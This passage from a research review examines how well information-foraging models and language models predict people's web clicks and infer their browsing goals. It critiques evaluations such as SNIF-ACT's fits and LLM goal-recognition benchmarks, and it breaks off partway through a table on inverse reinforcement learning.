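Bayes' rule can only compare the goals it is given. Adding a goal called "something else", under which every link is equally likely to be clicked, partly solves this. Suppose that in the tent case this goal starts at 10%, with buying and repairing at 45% each. A click on link 1 lowers its probability to 6%, while a click on "A history of camping", which has no scent for either named goal, raises it to 49%. If the person is writing a school essay, the assistant still wouldn't know that, but it would have good reason to stop assuming they want a tent.

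To find the essay, the model has to come up with new goals as it goes. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied how people do this, using a game in which observers guess the word a player is spelling with lettered blocks. Nine to eleven blocks can spell between about 150 and 800 English words, and checking every word against every move is slow. Their program instead uses the blocks to propose words. If the tower so far reads "ink", it might propose "pink". It then judges each proposal by how sensible the player's moves would have been for someone spelling that word. If the player had put a "t" on top of the "p", "pink" would become very unlikely, even though it still fits the letters "ink". After each move, the program adds a few new proposals, reweights the old ones, and keeps only a small number.

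The test uses the same kind of choice rule as SNIF-ACT, but with the effort of reaching the goal in place of scent. The program was about as accurate as a version that considered every possible word, and it used a fraction of the computation. When the early moves suggested a plausible but wrong word, both the program and the human participants were slow to abandon it.

The block game's dictionary contains every possible goal, even if the program doesn't search it, but no such list exists for a person browsing the Web. The closest equivalent is Wikispeedia, a game in which players click links to get from one Wikipedia article to another, so every article is a possible target. *Human navigation of information networks* describes models that predict a player's target from the first few clicks. One model treats each click as a choice among all the links on the page and ranks articles by how probable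 the observed path would be if each were the target. This is very nearly the Bayesian inversion described above, with every target equally likely at the start.

A likelihood based on scent alone would also miss part of how people play the game. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025) explains that players tend to jump first to hubs, articles with very many links, because they can reach almost anything from there. A player looking for a Portuguese poet might click "Europe" without any interest in the continent. Wikispeedia's predictor learned from recorded games how much weight to give hubs at each step. Ordinary readers may behave differently, since they often have no precise target, and *Navigating Knowledge* warns that paths from such games don't necessarily represent natural reading.

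### What a language model could add, and what exists

Given the pages a person has visited, a language model could propose goals in plain words, including ones no designer thought of. It could then score how promising each visible link would look to a person with each goal. It would not be misled by "tents we no longer repair", and it could tell buying tent poles from selling them. The choice rule would turn those scores into click probabilities, and Bayes' rule would use them to calculate how probable each goal is given the person's clicks.

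A language model's scores have no natural scale, so a designer would have to fit τ to real clicks before the probabilities meant anything. The designer also risks counting the evidence twice. If the model proposes "repair" because the person opened a repair guide, and rates that goal as likely for the same reason, the click shouldn't raise the goal's probability again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues deal with this by dividing each new goal's weight by the chance that their program would have proposed it. Their program can calculate that chance, but a designer using a language model would have to estimate it, perhaps by asking for proposals many times.

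An example in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (2026) suggests one reason not to simply ask the language model what the person wants. The model was given a single move in a block-stacking task and a list of possible goals. It assigned every goal the same likelihood, on the grounds that the move could be a step towards many of them. That reasoning is mistaken. In the tent case, Link 1 is a sensible click for both goals, but it raises the probability of "buy" from 0.50 to 0.76.

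No published system appears to combine a foraging model's probabilities for clicks, returns and departures with goals proposed by a language model and an explicit probability for each goal, though several have some of these parts. In the 1990s, Drummond, Ionescu and Holte's *A Learning Agent that Assists the Browsing of Software Libraries* described an agent that inferred from ordinary browsing what a software designer was looking for and suggested items close to it. *Inferring Informational Goals from Free-Text Queries* (2013) took a Bayesian approach to people's requests for help with software, but its evidence was the words they typed.

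The closest method to the language model version infers goals from conversation. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes this method, called GOOD (Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog). GOOD keeps a list of goals in plain language, each with a probability. At every turn, it uses a language model to simulate a user with each goal and estimate how likely that user would be to say what the real user said. It then updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and it also adds new goals and drops poor ones. In principle, a designer could replace the user's remarks with clicks and have the language model choose among the links on a page.

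Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, infer shoppers' beliefs from their clicks and the options they passed over. Their system reads the page behind each action in a set of Amazon shopping sessions and sorts the available options into main choices, secondary choices and irrelevant ones. A language model then suggests beliefs that would explain the choice, and must cite both the option taken and one the shopper rejected. Later stages combine these beliefs into a profile of the shopper, so the system is aimed more at lasting preferences than at the goal of the current search.

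Chen and colleagues say they want to find the most probable beliefs given the behaviour, but the language model produces its suggestions without computing any likelihoods. In one example, a shopper picks an air freshener called "Cashmere Vanilla (Tassel Ceramic)" from eight varieties, and the system infers a taste for subtle luxury. A Bayesian would want to know how often shoppers without that taste pick the same one, which would be one time in eight if they chose at random.

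The system is also expensive. Building a profile of one shopper with around 275 recorded actions took about 622 language model calls and cost about $79. Reconstructing what was on the page accounted for about 96% of the text fed into the model. Chen and colleagues didn't try to make this efficient, and could have saved a lot by processing actions on the same page together. But a Bayesian inversion would also have to reconstruct the pages.

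## How well do foraging models predict where people click?

A foraging model can reveal people's goals only if its click probabilities are roughly right for each goal, and researchers have tested only part of this requirement. When an experimenter gives a group of people the same goal, the models predict fairly well which links the group will favour. They predict an individual's next click much less accurately, and most of the tests didn't measure that.

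### Ninety-one clicks

Fu and Pirolli tested version 1.0 of SNIF-ACT on recordings of four people from PARC and Stanford, who thought aloud while they worked on two tasks. One was the search for *Antz* posters. In the other, participants played an events organiser at a Louisiana university who had to find out when a comedy troupe was coming and get a photograph of the troupe. The recordings contain 91 clicks on links.

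For each click, the program ranked all the links on the page by scent, and Fu and Pirolli noted the rank of the link the person had chosen. People clicked the top-ranked link 19 times and the second-ranked link 15 times, so the top two links accounted for 37% of the clicks. On a page with thirty links, two links picked at random would account for about 7%. Scent therefore helps predict what an individual will click, and Pirolli and Card had earlier found a similar pattern in people's choices of clusters in Scatter/Gather. But people passed over the link with the strongest scent about four times out of five.

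Fu and Pirolli also ranked the links by their position on the page. People clicked the first link only twice and the second three times. Clicks peaked around the fourth link and then declined slowly. Scent predicted the clicks significantly better than position did, although their effects are hard to separate because links with strong scent tended to be near the top (the correlation was 0.64).

This test has two weaknesses for anyone who wants to use the model to infer what users want from their clicks. Fu and Pirolli tested the model on the same recordings they had used to adjust it. They also checked only the order of the links, whereas Bayes' rule requires the probability of a click on each one. If scents were as widely spread as Fu and Pirolli expected, the choice rule should give the strongest link nearly all the clicks on many pages. In the recordings, that link got 21%. Either the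 scents on these pages were much closer together, or the model gives the strongest link far too high a probability, and a test based on rank can't show which.

### Seventy-four people on two websites

Version 2.0 had a larger test. Participants installed a recording program and worked wherever they liked on questions about two websites, Yahoo's help pages and ParcWeb, PARC's internal site. Each site had eight questions, such as how to stop spam reaching a Yahoo email account or where to download an expense report. Fu and Pirolli had 590 usable sessions from 74 people.

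They ran the model on each page as many times as people had made a choice there, then compared how often people and the model clicked each link. They measured the match with R², the share of the variation in people's click counts that the model's counts account for. R² is 1 when the two sets of counts rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

In a separate simulation, they let each model navigate the sites freely and recorded how often it reached a page that answered the question. The last column below gives the difference between each model's success rate and people's, averaged over all 16 questions and calculated from the published rates.

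| Model | R² for link choice, Yahoo | R² for link choice, ParcWeb | Average gap in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIF-ACT 2.0 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 11 points |
| SNIF-ACT 1.0 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 20 points |
| Position model | 0.45 | 0.03 | 48 points |

Version 2.0 does better mainly because its simulated users can stop reading before the end of the page. People often chose 22 links that version 1.0 didn't, and 19 of those came early on the page. Version 1.0 often chose 19 links that people didn't, and 14 of those were at the bottom.

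The free-roaming runs show the same thing. No participant found the answers to four of the ParcWeb questions. Version 1.0 found them in 7% to 24% of its runs, presumably because it considered links at the bottom of pages that people never reached. Version 2.0 never found them, so it matched people better on these questions. But it did worse than people on most of the easier questions. For example, 94% of participants found the 2002 holiday schedule, while Version 2.0 found it in 63% of its runs.

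Despite its name, the Position model also uses scent, as do the other two models in the table. At each link, it decides whether to stop reading based only on how far down the page it is. When it stops, it clicks the link with the strongest scent so far, and it never goes back to an earlier page. Its 0.03 on ParcWeb shows that this stopping rule is a bad one, but position may still help predict clicks. Fu and Pirolli's direct comparison of scent with position is the one based on 91 clicks, though it's hard to see how version 2.0 could have reached 0.91 on Yahoo if its scent scores had been badly wrong.

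Some of the improvement over version 1.0 may come from tuning, since Fu and Pirolli used the constant k to fit the data. I doubt that tuning explains much of it, because they used one value of k for both sites and all 16 questions.

### What the fit leaves out

The experimenters asked participants not to use the sites' search boxes. Fu and Pirolli discarded the sessions in which people used them anyway, along with those in which people never went past the home page. They then dropped the least visited 30% of pages, those with fewer than five visits on Yahoo or three on ParcWeb, because visits to these pages looked more random than systematic.

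That makes sense for a tool that helps designers see where most visitors will go. An assistant, however, has to serve the person who types a query or visits a page that nobody else has opened. Many pages on both sites had only one visit.

When the model chose a different link from the person, Fu and Pirolli moved it to the page the person had actually opened, so its mistakes couldn't build up. Without this resetting, a model that matched the person's choice 70% of the time would follow the person's path for five clicks only 17% of the time. The link-choice figures are therefore a poor guide to how well SNIF-ACT simulates a whole visit. Resetting isn't a problem for goal inference, though, because an assistant can see which page the user is on and needs only the probability of the next click from there.

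A more serious limitation is that the click counts were totals over many people. Suppose people and a model each make 60 clicks, 40 of them on the same popular link. Each spreads the other 20 over ten links, but the two sets of ten have no links in common. The R² is about 0.95, even though the model never chose any of the links that received a third of people's clicks.

Fu and Pirolli's model still fit the data when they left out links that people and the model had both chosen fewer than five times. R² stayed at 0.91 on Yahoo and fell only to 0.64 on ParcWeb. But popular pages still mattered a great deal, because fewer than ten pages on each site attracted most of the participants, and a model can get a high R² by identifying those pages.

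Even a model that matches the click totals perfectly may be little help in predicting what one person will click. Suppose 40 people with broken tent poles visit a camping website, and 20 click "Spare parts" while 20 click "Repair guides". A model that sends half its simulated users to each link has an R² of 1, but its prediction of which link the next person will click is no better than chance. The model may also miss a pattern. For example, everyone who clicked "Spare parts" may have mended a tent before and already known how.

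A model that predicts the next click poorly can still be useful for inferring goals. If it gives a link a 20% chance of being clicked under one goal and 5% under another, a click is unlikely in either case, but one that happens favours the first goal by four to one. The inference depends on that ratio being accurate. Fu and Pirolli didn't test this. They scored each session only under the question the participant was trying to answer, and didn't check whether the same clicks would have fitted one of the site's other seven questions just as well.

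### When people give up

The evidence that scent predicts when people leave a site is weaker than the evidence that it predicts where they click. In the first test, the average scent of the pages fell just before people left a site, and the next page they visited tended to have a stronger scent, as the theory predicts. But Fu and Pirolli recorded few departures, and the drop wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.56). Recordings of people thinking aloud offer some support, since participants often made remarks such as "maybe I should try another search engine" shortly before leaving.

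Fu and Pirolli nevertheless used this finding as the basis for version 2.0's rule for going back. In the larger test, they compared how often people and the model went back from each page, and got an R² of 0.80 on Yahoo and 0.73 on ParcWeb. That is better evidence for the rule, but participants went back only 141 times in 590 sessions, so a few pages where many people went back could account for much of the match.

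Fu and Pirolli also looked at how many clicks people made before they stopped moving forward, which averaged 2.31. In the manuscript of their paper, they report that SNIF-ACT 2.0 reproduced the cumulative distribution of these counts with an R² of 0.976. The Law of Surfing, which ignores the pages' content, had an R² of 0.984. Any cumulative curve rises steadily, so many models will fit one well. This result gives no particular support to the idea that people stop because the scent has dropped.

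Simulations of people using search engines have had a related problem. According to Maxwell and Azzopardi, most simulated searchers make decisions at random, regardless of what they have read or need to know. Such a simulator might reproduce the average length of a search quite well, but you couldn't use it to infer a searcher's goal from their decisions, because it would give each decision the same probability whatever the goal was. Maxwell and Azzopardi designed a simulated searcher that decides which results to inspect based on a record of what it has seen and what it considers relevant. A model of stopping needs something similar before we can treat a decision to stop as evidence of what someone wants.

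### Predictions for whole sites

The main published test of WUFIS used relevance ratings, not clicks. Chi and colleagues ran the program on 19 websites, ranging from a company site with 27 pages to a volunteering site with about 12,000. For each site, they entered an information need and took the ten pages where the most simulated users ended up. A judge then rated each page's relevance to the need from 0 to 10, without knowing which version of the program had picked it.

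One version of the program used only the cues visible at the link, a second used only the words on the destination page, and the third, the full program, combined the two. The full program had the highest average rating, at 7.54, followed by the destination version at 6.69 and the link version at 5.20.

The link version's average of 5.20 seems to count as zeros the eight sites where the program couldn't fully extract the link cues. On the other eleven sites, the link version averaged about 9.1, compared with 7.7 for the combined version and 6.7 for the destination version. The low overall average therefore may not count against the theory, which says that information scent comes from what people can see before they click.

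High ratings mean that the simulated users arrived at relevant pages. A good search engine would get high ratings too, and real people often end up on pages that don't help them. The ratings are therefore better evidence that WUFIS can find information than that it models people accurately, although Chi and colleagues mention earlier case studies in which its predictions matched actual use.

*The Bloodhound project* (Chi, Rosien and colleagues, 2003) compared predictions with real behaviour on a larger scale, using 1,385 sessions by 244 people on four websites. Bloodhound estimates the probability that users will reach the pages they are looking for, and the study reports that its predictions correlated with how people navigated. This result isn't independent of the evidence for SNIF-ACT, because Fu and Pirolli took their 590 sessions from the same collection. Bloodhound would probably predict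 better if it included satisficing, which nearly doubled SNIF-ACT's R² on ParcWeb.

Fu and Pirolli report an r² of 0.79 between real navigation times and those predicted by MESA, Miller and Remington's model, across a variety of tasks, site structures and qualities of link label. This is good evidence that people read down a page until a link looks good enough. But MESA relies on human ratings of relevance, so the result isn't evidence that a program can calculate scent.

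The PFIS models (Programmer Flow by Information Scent) adapt WUFIS to source code to predict how programmers move between parts of a program. Unlike the SNIF-ACT tests, the work on PFIS2 allowed for programmers' goals to change as they worked.

### Can language models do better?

A language model can also serve as a forward model, and researchers have begun to test language models on the actions of individual people. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used records of 31,865 Amazon shopping sessions by 3,526 people. At each step, the language model was given a simplified version of the current page and all the shopper's earlier actions in the session. It had to predict whether the shopper would click, type or leave, and what they would click on if they clicked.

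The best model that relied on prompting alone, DeepSeek-R1, was right 11.86% of the time. Shoppers left without buying anything in 27,433 sessions, and these departures make up about 14% of all actions after the first in each session. If the test sessions were typical, a program that always guessed "leave" would have beaten every prompted model in the study.

Lu and colleagues did better by training small models on real shopping sessions. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 4.25% to 16.67%, and to 17.26% when the data also included a reason for each action. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote these reasons after seeing what each shopper did, and Lu and colleagues say they aren't meant to reproduce what the shopper was thinking. The reasons helped a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, much more, raising its accuracy from 9.31% to 15.77%. Made-up reasons can therefore improve predictions of what people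 do, so better predictions don't show that the reasons are true.

The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier. Current ones are far more capable, but it isn't clear how much that helps here. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 9.34%, lower than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 at 11.69%, and a small model trained on shoppers' clicks beat both. A model can be good at shopping tasks without being able to predict which of several reasonable things a particular shopper will do next. Some of those choices may be impossible to predict from the screen, however good the model is.

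A newer model used much more information about each person. For *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) recorded everything that 20 people did on their phones for a month, about 1,800 hours of use. Their model, LongNAP, searches a person's history for relevant episodes and then predicts the next several actions in words. For the main results, they trained a separate model for each person.

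Another language model scored each prediction from 0 to 1 on how similar it was to what the person did. About 17% of LongNAP's predictions scored at least 0.5, which Shaikh and colleagues count as well aligned, and this rose to 26% for its most confident predictions. Its average score was 39% higher than the best prompted model's. When they trained it on some people and tested it on others, its lead over the best alternative shrank to 13%, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from training on the individual's own data.

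A score of 0.5 is a fairly loose match. In one example, the person kept switching between a cricket match and some charts from a machine learning experiment. A predicted sequence scored 0.52 even though at one point it had the person scrolling through the charts when they had gone back to the cricket. The prediction was right about the two activities but not about when the person would do each. That might be enough for an assistant, which can be useful if it knows that someone is both watching cricket and monitoring an experiment, even if it can't predict their next tap.

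SNIF-ACT 1.0 scored 21%, and Lu and colleagues' best model and LongNAP each scored 17%, but these scores measure different things. SNIF-ACT had a written statement of the person's goal, and its test included only moments when the person clicked a link. Lu and colleagues' models didn't have the goal and had to predict searches and departures as well as clicks. LongNAP had to predict several actions across any app on the phone, though it could get credit for roughly correct predictions.

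No published study appears to have run a foraging model and a language model on the same sessions. A fair comparison would give both models the same goal and pages, then score the probability each assigned to the link the person clicked. Repeating the test with the wrong goals would show how much each model's predictions depend on the goal. For instance, a shopping model that has learned that people usually click the first result could predict clicks quite well, yet give almost the same predictions for a buyer as for someone with a broken pole.

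## How well have goals been recovered from browsing?

Language models can often infer what a person was doing in a session from what was on the screen, without using any theory of foraging. Nobody has shown that a foraging model can do the same or improve on a language model's inferences.

Inferring goals from browsing is hard to test because it requires sessions where the user's goal is known. Scaria, Philip and colleagues (2014) pointed out that most browsing logs collected in the background don't record which page the person was trying to reach. Researchers have had to compare their guesses with something else, and what the scores mean depends heavily on what they chose.

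### Keywords that fit the pages

Chi and colleagues tested IUNIS, their algorithm for turning a path through a website into keywords, on Xerox's log for 18 May 1998. They randomly picked ten six-page paths from those that recurred in the log. They put each path's pages in a booklet and had IUNIS list 20 keywords for the path. Eight people at PARC read the booklets and rated how well each of the ten lists described each path's pages, from 1 (not relevant) to 5 (highly relevant).

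The judges gave the list that IUNIS produced for a path an average rating of 4.58, compared with 1.97 for the lists for other paths. They also chose the list that best fitted each booklet, and on average picked the right one 5.6 times out of 10, compared with the one they would be expected to get by guessing.

The keywords scored well as descriptions of the pages visited, but the judges compared them only with those pages, and nobody asked the users what they had wanted. Suppose a visitor looking for a printer driver opened six pages of printer advertisements and never found the driver. A list containing "printer", "colour" and "price" would get a high rating because it describes those pages very well. Chi and colleagues argued that the path need not contain the information a user is seeking, as long as it contains the same kind of information. That may be true of many visits, but they couldn't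 check it with this test.

The comparison was also easy. IUNIS takes its keywords from the pages on the path and their neighbours, so you would expect a list to match its own path better than nine other paths. Chi and colleagues didn't test a simpler list, such as the most distinctive words on the six pages, so we can't tell whether giving later pages more weight or spreading the weights through the site's links helped.

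Heer and Chi (2002) ran a user study to measure how accurately various methods could group sessions by the users' interests. These groups can help a site's owner understand who visits and why. They are less useful to an assistant, because someone in the group interested in tents might want it to look for either prices or spare parts.

### Foraging labels

In *Beyond the Click*, Zerhoudi and Granitzer used the theory's concepts on a much larger scale. They had language models label every action in 50,942 sessions with one of six states, including "following scent", "poor scent" and "leaving patch". The sessions came from AOL web searches, the programming site Stack Overflow and the film-rating site MovieLens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed the labels, and GPT-4o challenged them and made the final choice.

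The system's labels agreed with those of three doctoral students 92.4% of the time on 500 sessions. Agreement would probably be lower on new sessions, because Zerhoudi and Granitzer adjusted their prompts using the same 500. The students, like the models, were interpreting logs, so the figure doesn't measure how often they or the models were right about the user.

Zerhoudi and Granitzer then tested whether the labels helped predict four things: whether a session would continue, whether the next action would be positive (such as a click or a high rating), whether the user would explore something new, and whether the session would succeed. They trained one model on behaviour alone (the text and type of each action), a second on behaviour and the labels, and a third on behaviour and the same labels shuffled within each session.

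The third model, the shuffled control, is there because even a meaningless extra input can change how a neural network trains and improve its score. If shuffled labels help as much as correctly placed ones, the improvement doesn't come from information about when the user met poor scent.

The table gives the average change in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a model finds most of the cases it should and raises few false alarms.

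| Sessions | Gain over behaviour alone | Gain over shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens film ratings | +7.7% | +0.4% |
| Stack Overflow | +0.5% | −0.4% |
| AOL web search | +0.8% | −0.1% |

On web search, the closest of the three to ordinary browsing, the real labels did no better than the shuffled ones. On film ratings, the real labels did slightly better. The most impressive gain was in predicting a MovieLens session's success from its first three events, where the real labels raised F1 from 0.667 to 0.773, but the shuffled labels raised it to 0.785. The starting score was also very low, since a model can get 0.667 on evenly divided data by always answering "yes".

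The labels may still be useful. Behaviour alone already scored above 0.95 on two of the four web search tasks, which left little room for improvement. The control is also strict, because shuffling changes the order of the labels but keeps their number. A session with five "poor scent" labels still has five afterwards. If that number is informative, both models benefit from it, and the last column of the table doesn't include that benefit.

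Even so, much of what the labels added on MovieLens may have little to do with foraging. Zerhoudi and Granitzer's definitions count a high rating as "foraging success" and a low one as "poor scent", so the labels partly give the model the user's ratings. The labelling models were also given each session in full, so the label on an early action could reflect later events that an assistant following a live session wouldn't know about.

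The labels describe states, not goals. "Poor scent" applies equally to a shopper who can't find a cheap tent and a tent owner who can't find a pole. Like leaving a page, the label is mostly evidence against the goals that the page serves well. Whoever assigns it also needs some idea of the goal beforehand, because scent depends on the goal.

### Guessing the task behind a session

In *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories*, Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues (2025) tested goal inference without asking any users. They used the kind of recorded sessions that developers already have for training AI agents to operate websites and phones. For each recording, someone first specifies a task, such as booking a train ticket, and a person then carries it out while software records the screens and actions. Agents learn to produce the actions from the task, but Berkovitch and colleagues reversed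 this by giving people and language models the actions and asking them to identify the task.

A guess fully matched the original task only if any reasonable way of completing one would also complete the other. "Purchase a train ticket to Edinburgh" is only a partial match for "Purchase the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh", because a ticket for a later train would satisfy the first but not the second. The table gives the share of full matches.

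| Who guessed | Web sessions | Phone sessions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 76% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 57% |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 59% |

Most of people's other guesses partly matched the task, and only 7% on the web and 2% on phones missed it altogether.

Some of the two observers' errors came from a lack of evidence in the recording. On phones, their guesses matched each other 94% of the time but matched the original task only 76% of the time. For example, if the task was to turn on WiFi and it was already on, the recording just showed someone looking at the WiFi settings, so both observers might reasonably guess that looking at the settings was the whole task.

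In one web session, the task was to book a truck with 12-inch wheels. The only truck on the page that had them was also the cheapest, so both observers wrongly wrote that the person wanted the cheapest truck. Someone with either goal would have clicked the same truck, so the click wasn't evidence for one goal over the other. The observers chose the more common reason for picking a truck, which is consistent with Bayes' rule.

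GPT-4's descriptions of goals tended to be too general, while Gemini often identified the task but got a date or place wrong. Both sometimes described a goal that the person couldn't have had at the start. For example, if someone looking for recent news about Apple stock opened an article, the model might say their goal was to read that particular article. IUNIS has a similar weakness, since it treats what people found as what they were looking for.

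Typed search queries also helped, because they often state the goal outright, and both people and models did well on a group of phone sessions that contained them. The percentages in the table therefore measure how well people and models infer goals from everything on the screen. A test based on clicks alone would probably be harder.

*Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025) improved on the models' performance by dividing the work into two stages. In the first, a small language model summarises each screen and what the user did there. In the second, another model, trained on example sessions, infers the goal from the summaries alone. The first model may also speculate about what the user is trying to do, but only in a separate field, which the program discards.

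Cohen and colleagues broke each goal down into facts, such as the destination and date of a flight, and calculated F1 from the facts shared by the real and inferred goals. On web sessions, the two-stage system scored 0.752 using Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B. The same small model scored 0.659 when it inferred the goal from the full session in one step, and the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.730. On phone sessions, the two-stage system scored 0.630 and the large model scored 0.634.

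The lead over the large model on web sessions is slim. A language model does the scoring, and its scores varied from one run to the next with a standard deviation of 0.016. The gain over the same small model is more convincing. It also has a practical benefit, because a model of this size could run on the user's own device, and the record of their browsing wouldn't have to leave it. (These scores give credit for partly correct goals, so they can't be compared directly with the percentages from Berkovitch and colleagues.)

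Some of the remaining errors were in the task descriptions used as correct answers. For example, a phone task might be to delete all emails from a certain sender when there were none, and no observer could infer that goal from the recording. Cohen and colleagues had experts watch 100 phone sessions and describe what each person seemed to be trying to do. When measured against the experts' descriptions, the two-stage system's score rose from 0.596 to 0.701, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rose from 0.635 to 0.724.

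The models are evidently better at interpreting recordings than their original scores suggest. But an assistant needs to know about the emails, because the person set out to delete them. The experts' descriptions, like the PARC judges' ratings, show whether a model's interpretation matches an observer's.

### What written tasks leave out

People who carry out a written task have one clear goal from start to finish. Berkovitch and colleagues acknowledge that real users switch between tasks, change their minds and make more mistakes. Each of their web sessions also took place on a single website, but someone trying to deal with a broken tent, for example, would probably visit several.

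They also assumed that every session had achieved its goal. Before scoring guesses by hand, they threw out sessions that hadn't, along with unreadable or otherwise faulty recordings, which together made up 17% of the phone examples and about 5% of the web examples. They counted a guess as wrong if the session didn't fulfil it. If the tent owner looked for a spare pole, failed to find one and bought a new tent, a guess of "repair" would be marked wrong. Yet an assistant would be most useful to this person while the search for a pole was failing.

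Written tasks also lack an underlying reason. A participant who books a truck for a dataset has no furniture to move, so researchers can't use the recording to test whether a model would work out that someone was moving house. The tests measure how well a model can recover an instruction about what to do on a site, but not whether it can recover the task goal behind it.

### What users said they wanted

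Two studies from 2026 got closer to users' own intentions. *GUIDE* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) recorded 54 novices thinking aloud as they worked on open-ended tasks in programs such as Photoshop, PowerPoint and Excel. Gemini 2.5 Pro used remarks such as "I'll try another color" to write down the person's immediate goal at each point, along with three plausible but wrong alternatives, and the researchers checked the results.

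The models in the test could see the screen but not hear the remarks. They had to pick the right goal from the four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 71.4%. It scored 65.4% on a stricter measure that required it to choose the real goal over each alternative in turn. The participants still had an assigned task, but they decided for themselves what to try next, and the answer key came from what they said at the time. An assistant would have to come up with the right goal itself, which is much harder than choosing from four.

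Yang and colleagues also tested whether models infer the goal more accurately when told which of nine states the user is in, such as exploring, debugging or feeling frustrated. Accuracy rose by only about one to two points. The nine states differ from the foraging states in *Beyond the Click*, but they are similar enough to suggest that better state labels wouldn't improve goal inference much.

States were far more useful for deciding whether someone needed help. Giving GPT-4o the state raised its accuracy on that question from 50% to 88%. To decide what kind of help to give, the models needed the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 62% of the time when given only the state and 83% when given both. The 83% may be inflated, because Yang and colleagues derived the goals and the right kind of help from the same spoken remarks, so the goal may sometimes have revealed the answer.

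*Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used intentions that people had typed in themselves. A phone manufacturer logged what 90 volunteers did on their phones over two months in 2024. When the software detected an app switch, it prompted the volunteer for a short statement of what they intended to do, which produced 13,149 stated intentions. The models had to divide a stream of actions into segments and state the intention behind each one.

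Yan and colleagues measured how close in meaning each inferred intention was to the one the person had typed. A score of 1 would mean the two were equivalent, but a score of 0.5 doesn't mean half of the intentions were right. Commercial models not trained on this data scored between 0.17 and 0.32, while four small open models scored between 0.47 and 0.50 after training on it.

Training probably taught the models more than how to infer intentions. A separate measure of shared wording rose from below 9 to about 50 out of 100, so the models had also learned to phrase their answers as the participants did. The people in this test had contributed earlier sessions to the training data, so the models could have learned their habits. The trained models also divided the actions correctly more than 96% of the time, compared with 20% for GPT-4o, perhaps because they had learned to look for a change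 of app. Even a model that is good at inferring intentions will struggle to name the right one if it divides the actions in the wrong place.

GPT-4o scored higher at predicting a person's next intention (0.32) than at interpreting their current actions (0.25). It made the prediction from the person's earlier intentions, the time and a short profile, without seeing their current actions. The comparison is rough because errors in dividing up the actions affected only the interpretation score. Still, it suggests that a good prior based on what someone has wanted before can be as informative as watching them.

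Chen and colleagues also had user interviews and surveys, but they used them to check their profiles of shoppers' attitudes and personalities. They didn't learn from them what a shopper wanted in a particular session.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model in the test by Yang and colleagues, came out in September 2025. Today's models would probably do better, particularly at reading screens and getting details right, but they still couldn't tell from a click on the truck whether the person cared about its price or its wheels.

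### The missing comparison

As with predicting clicks, no published study appears to have compared a foraging model with a language model at recovering goals from the same sessions. In a fair test, participants would have their own goals and write them down before browsing. The researchers would record every link on each page and how far each participant scrolled, to know which links the participant could have seen. They would score sessions with typed queries separately, because a query may reveal the goal before the first click.

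Each method would then get the same session and the same list of goals, containing the real one and several that other visitors to the site had written down. The foraging model would compute the scent of every link under each goal and apply Bayes' rule. One language model would estimate the probability of each goal directly. Another would rate how promising each link looked under each goal, and the choice rule would turn its ratings into click probabilities. The researchers should also include a much simpler method that compares the words of each goal with the pages visited. If the foraging model does no better than this method, its account of how people choose between links isn't improving the inference.

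The score should depend on the probability each method assigns to the real goal after every click. Counting correct guesses isn't enough, because an assistant also needs to estimate when it might be wrong. Suppose there are two possible goals and ten sessions. One method assigns 70% to its favoured goal every time and is right in seven sessions. Another assigns 99% and is right in eight. The second is right more often but badly overconfident. On the usual logarithmic score, where values closer to zero are better, it averages −0.93, compared with −0.61 for the first method and −0.69 for a method that always assigns 50% to each goal.

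A control like the shuffled labels would also be useful. The researchers could keep the clicks but replace the links the person passed over with links from another page. If a method's guesses are just as good afterwards, it isn't using the passed-over links, which are the evidence that ought to give a foraging model its advantage. The control would also show whether language models already use this evidence without being told to.

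Researchers could run a smaller version of the test on existing data. Fu and Pirolli's 590 sessions come from two websites with eight questions each, so a method could try to identify which of a site's eight questions a participant was answering. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Researchers could also use the web recordings from Berkovitch and colleagues' work. These capture whole pages, including the parts below the bottom of the screen, so a program could calculate the scent of links that the person didn't click, though it couldn't determine which of them the person had seen.

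Wikispeedia, the Wikipedia link game, offers much more data, and the target of every path is known. A language model could try to predict players' targets from their first few clicks, as the models in *Human navigation of information networks* do. But the game tells players which article to find, so it has the same weakness as the written tasks.

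## Can a model that predicts behaviour well still infer the wrong goal?

A model can predict a person's behaviour perfectly and still infer the wrong goal, because a mistake about how people search can cancel out a mistake about what they want. Researchers can catch such errors when participants write down their goals, but an assistant usually has only the behaviour.

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what people value from what they do. It represents their values as a reward function, which assigns numbers to actions and outcomes. It looks for a reward function that explains the behaviour under an assumed model of how people make decisions. Inferring a goal from clicks is a small case of the same problem, with a model such as SNIF-ACT as the decision model.

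Skalse and Abate (2022) point out in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that people use inverse reinforcement learning either to copy a skill or to learn what someone prefers. A robot copying a skill can use a wrong reward function as long as it produces the right movements. An assistant acting for a user needs to know what the user prefers, so a wrong reward function is a problem even if it produces the right behaviour.

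### One departure, several explanations

Suppose a camping website gives the tent owner useful information at a rate that halves every two minutes. The owner leaves when that rate falls to what they could get elsewhere plus the effort of reading. They leave after two minutes, which fits all of these explanations (the figures are units of value per minute):

| Explanation | Starting rate | Rate elsewhere | Effort of reading | Time of departure |
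|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild interest | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 minutes |
| Better alternative | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2 minutes |
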